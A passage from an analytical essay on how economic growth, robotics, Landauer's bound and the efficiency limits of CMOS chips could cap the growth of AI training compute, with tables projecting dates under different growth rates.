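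### How fast a share of output can rise

Even very fast economic growth would raise the ceiling slowly compared with recent growth in compute. Suppose AI spending has reached a fixed share of output. In the long run, yearly growth factors then follow

growth in compute = growth in output × growth in price-performance.

The table assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year.

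| Yearly growth in output | Yearly growth in compute | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.40 times | 6.8 |
| 3%, about the recent average | 1.44 times | 6.3 |
| 12%, about the peak in East Asia | 1.57 times | 5.1 |
| 30%, often called "explosive" | 1.82 times | 3.8 |
| 154% | 3.55 times | 1.8 |

The last row matches the recent growth in the speed of the largest training systems. If economic output grew 30% a year, faster than any large economy has ever sustained, compute would still contribute less than half as much to progress as it does at the growth rate in the last row. A ceiling that rises with output would therefore make a slowdown milder but would not prevent it.

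Spending on computing could grow faster than the economy for some years by taking a larger share of output. Explosive economic growth might even require a larger share. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* considers a world with software as efficient as the human brain. If chips did not improve, that world would have to invest about 45% of its output in new computing hardware for its economy to grow more than 30% a year.

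The table leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Epoch AI reports an estimate of the combined effect from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which full automation arrives around 2040 if partial automation speeds up growth and research, and in 2053 if it does not. Both dates look late now, but the 13-year gap is a good reason not to treat the ceiling as fixed.

### Robots that build factories and power plants

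Robots are the best reason to think the ceiling could rise much faster. Software alone cannot build a power plant, but robots that could build and run mines, power plants and chip factories, and make more robots, would raise the limits on money, electricity and construction together. People who expect AI to take over AI research soon often expect such robots to follow, because designing and controlling them are also research problems.

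Compute growth would depend on how quickly this robot industry could double in size. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, the industry would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, to keep compute growing 3.55-fold a year. People build much more slowly. *GATE* cites a review of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. If the robot industry doubled every two years, compute would grow about twofold a year.

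So far there is little evidence that robots could do this. Even the idea that they might shorten construction times is very speculative, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, it described progress in general-purpose robots as unimpressive and noted that skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to the real world. It also estimated that nearly 40% of American jobs can be done entirely remotely, so AI could raise output considerably before robots work well.

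The first robots would also have to be built in existing factories, so robots seem more likely to shorten a slowdown that begins around 2028 than to prevent it.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics sets limits that no amount of money can move. The best-known limit on computation is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

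of heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which one.

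An Nvidia H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. How far the chip is from the physical bound depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. The paper assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would need 16 times as many switches. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses roughly 5,000 to 500,000 times the minimum energy.

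### The limits of present chips

Chips of the present kind, known as CMOS, cannot get that close to the bound. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors often takes more energy than switching them. Ho and colleagues combine the two costs:

energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage².

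Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. Ho and colleagues ran the calculation many times, drawing each quantity's value at random from a plausible range. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

The energy efficiency of graphics processors such as the H100 has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, and the range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold would take about 14 to 27 years. Present technology would therefore reach its limit between the late 2030s and the late 2040s.

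*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted in 2016 that chips would reach the bit-erasure bound in 15 to 60 years. It assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as it had from 1946 to 2009. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years instead, the same improvement would take about 26 to 103 years.

### Turning distance into years

Even if chips reach a limit on efficiency, developers can increase total compute by building more chips and power plants, though heat would eventually limit it. *GATE* caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming ideal CMOS chips that use energy equal to 1% of the heat the Earth gives off. The cap counts 4-bit operations and is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ operations a year at 16-bit precision. The world's AI chips in January 2026 could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ a year at top speed.

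The time left depends mostly on the growth rate. A tenfold increase takes about 1.8 years at 3.55-fold a year and 6.8 years at 1.4-fold. The table compares continued growth at 3.55-fold a year with a path on which growth slows to 1.4-fold a year at the end of 2028, when spending stops rising. The first row uses the IEA's projection of world electricity demand in 2030.

| Bound on the world's total compute | Distance from January 2026 | Reached at 3.55-fold a year | Reached if growth drops after 2028 |
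|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All the electricity the world uses in 2030, with ideal CMOS chips | 70,000 times | late 2034 | about 2051 |
| 1% of the Earth's heat output, with ideal CMOS chips | 26 million times | mid-2039 | about 2068 |

With the economic ceiling, compute reaches the first bound about 16 years later and the second about 29 years later. The dates without the ceiling are unrealistic unless the economy is transformed, because spending on compute would pass the world's present output in about five years, well before compute reached either bound.

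The exact positions of the bounds matter less when growth is faster. A tenfold error in the heat limit changes the date of reaching it by less than two years if growth is 3.55-fold a year, but by almost seven years if it is 1.4-fold.

### Engineering limits between money and physics

The later dates in the table assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing by a factor of 1.4 each year until 2051 or 2068. Present transistors probably cannot sustain this. After spending levels off, compute grows slowly and only through better chips, so engineering limits could slow it again within a few decades. This is the most serious objection to a sharp contrast between economic ceilings and physical bounds.

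The cost of electricity limits how far the price of computing can fall. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of powering it for five years at about $3,000. Even if chips became free, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, the total cost would fall about 2,300-fold.

*GATE* uses a much higher default ceiling, a 100,000-fold gain in price-performance. It assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, and it compares future 4-bit operations with the H100's 16-bit operations. Switching to 4 bits gives a one-time energy saving, and some calculations need more precision.

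The model also assumes that improvement slows as chips approach the ceiling. The growth rate is proportional to the distance left on a logarithmic scale, so chips that are halfway to the ceiling on that scale improve at half the original rate. The next table applies this rule to price-performance that initially grows 1.4-fold a year.

| Gain in price-performance | Years with no ceiling | Years with a 100,000-fold ceiling | Years with a 2,300-fold ceiling |
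|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| 100 times | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| 2,000 times | 23 | 37 | 94 |

The end of spending growth causes almost all of the slowdown in the first decade. The engineering limit matters far more for the second 2,000-fold gain that Nesov projected, and his estimate of about 22 years looks optimistic unless a new kind of chip replaces CMOS. The rule is only a convenient assumption, though, and chips could instead improve steadily until they were close to the limit and then stop improving more abruptly.

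The chip industry's forecasts support some caution. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The capacitance of a given length of wire has not fallen meaningfully for one or two decades.

A lack of research money, which worried one of Nesov's critics, may be a smaller problem than the physical ceiling. Under the default settings in *GATE*, which are uncertain, the rate of improvement would take about 47 years to halve if research spending stayed constant, ignoring the physical ceiling.

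Another engineering limit could take effect much sooner. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's finding that the time needed to move data within and between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, runs would reach the lower figure in mid-2027 and the upper one in late 2031. If it grew 1.4-fold a year, reaching them would take about 9 and 29 years.

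If the lower figure is right, developers could reach this limit before they run short of money. But the limit applies only to single training runs, so they could still use more chips for experiments, serving users or training several models at once.

Reversible chips could move some of these limits. They would avoid erasing information and could recover much of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat, so Landauer's bound would not limit them in the same way. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* reports that ideas from reversible computing already save some energy in existing chips. But Ho and colleagues leave reversible chips out of their estimate because such chips would require a substantial redesign. At the recent rate of progress, engineers have until about the early 2040s to make them practical before CMOS chips stop getting more efficient.
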